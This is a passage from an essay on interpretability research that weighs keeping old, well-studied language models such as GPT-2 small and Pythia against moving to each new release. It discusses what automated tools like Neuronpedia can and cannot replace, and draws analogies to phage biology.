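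A reasonable policy is to use the simplest and best-studied model that does what the researcher wants to explain. For a task like IOI, that is still GPT-2 small or Pythia. Studying how an ability develops requires saved checkpoints, so Pythia, Olmo 3 or Olmicro would be a better choice. Gemma 3 has the most complete public tools for studying ordinary chat, and Qwen3 is a sensible first choice for reasoning. Researchers who pick the newest model by default will often spend months building tools that already exist for its predecessor.

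### Starting again on each model

Some researchers would not worry much about any of this, first because methods can stay useful after the specimens change. Biologists still count plaques, a technique older than the phage treaty, and activation patching works on models that didn't exist when Wang and colleagues used it on GPT-2 small. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on tasks with current models, where they can test whether a method helps. For that kind of research, a new model is another chance to test the method.

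They can also point out that some mechanisms recur, such as induction and previous-token heads. That is a good reason to look for familiar components in a new model, but researchers still have to check that they are there. In an abstract listed among the INTERPLAY workshop's *Accepted Papers*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani note that what researchers know about how language models represent language comes from work on BERT, GPT-2 and other early models. They therefore set out to study those models alongside newer ones, from Pythia to Llama 3.1.

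The most interesting reply is that automation could make it cheap to start again. If software can produce a useful account of each new model within days, researchers have less reason to keep an old one. Parts of this already exist:

- A visitor to Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 4 model can rank its 1,920 attention heads by how strongly they behave like induction or previous-token heads.
- In November 2026 the site announced data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community.
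- Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the code connecting TransformerLens to a new architecture.
- Nanda reported in 2025 that one of his students had built an agent for finding differences between two models in a day.

Automation will probably shorten the delays in the table above, but it is less clear whether it can replace the knowledge that researchers lose when they change models. A program that scores heads against known types can pick the wrong head, as Xu's search did in Pythia 1B, and it will miss types that nobody has described. Coverage that takes little effort to produce can also be narrow, as in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers only programming.

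Automation has not yet reproduced the slow correction of earlier findings. Researchers took four years, from 2022 to 2026, to go from first describing GPT-2 small's backup heads to testing a more general explanation, all on one set of weights. Gemma 2 was Google's newest Gemma family for under nine months and Gemma 3 for just over a year, so researchers who always switched to the latest model would have left both long before that stage.

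Faster automated research might shorten those four years to a few weeks. Researchers would still need to know when to trust its results, and the best-studied circuits for checking them are in old models, where an agent may remember the published answer. So for now, fast re-analysis is a good reason to survey every new model, but a weak one for abandoning the old models.

How much is lost also depends on where the new model comes from. T2 and T4 are close relatives, so much of what phage researchers knew about T2 remained true when they moved to T4. A latent's number in Gemma Scope 2 doesn't correspond to the same number in an SAE for Gemma 4, so researchers have to match the latent's description and any experiments on it to a latent in the new SAE, or repeat them. By contrast, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so findings about K3 may carry over to it, as most SAE latents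 carry over from a base model to its chat version. The attention layers that Moonshot replaced would still need to be studied from scratch.
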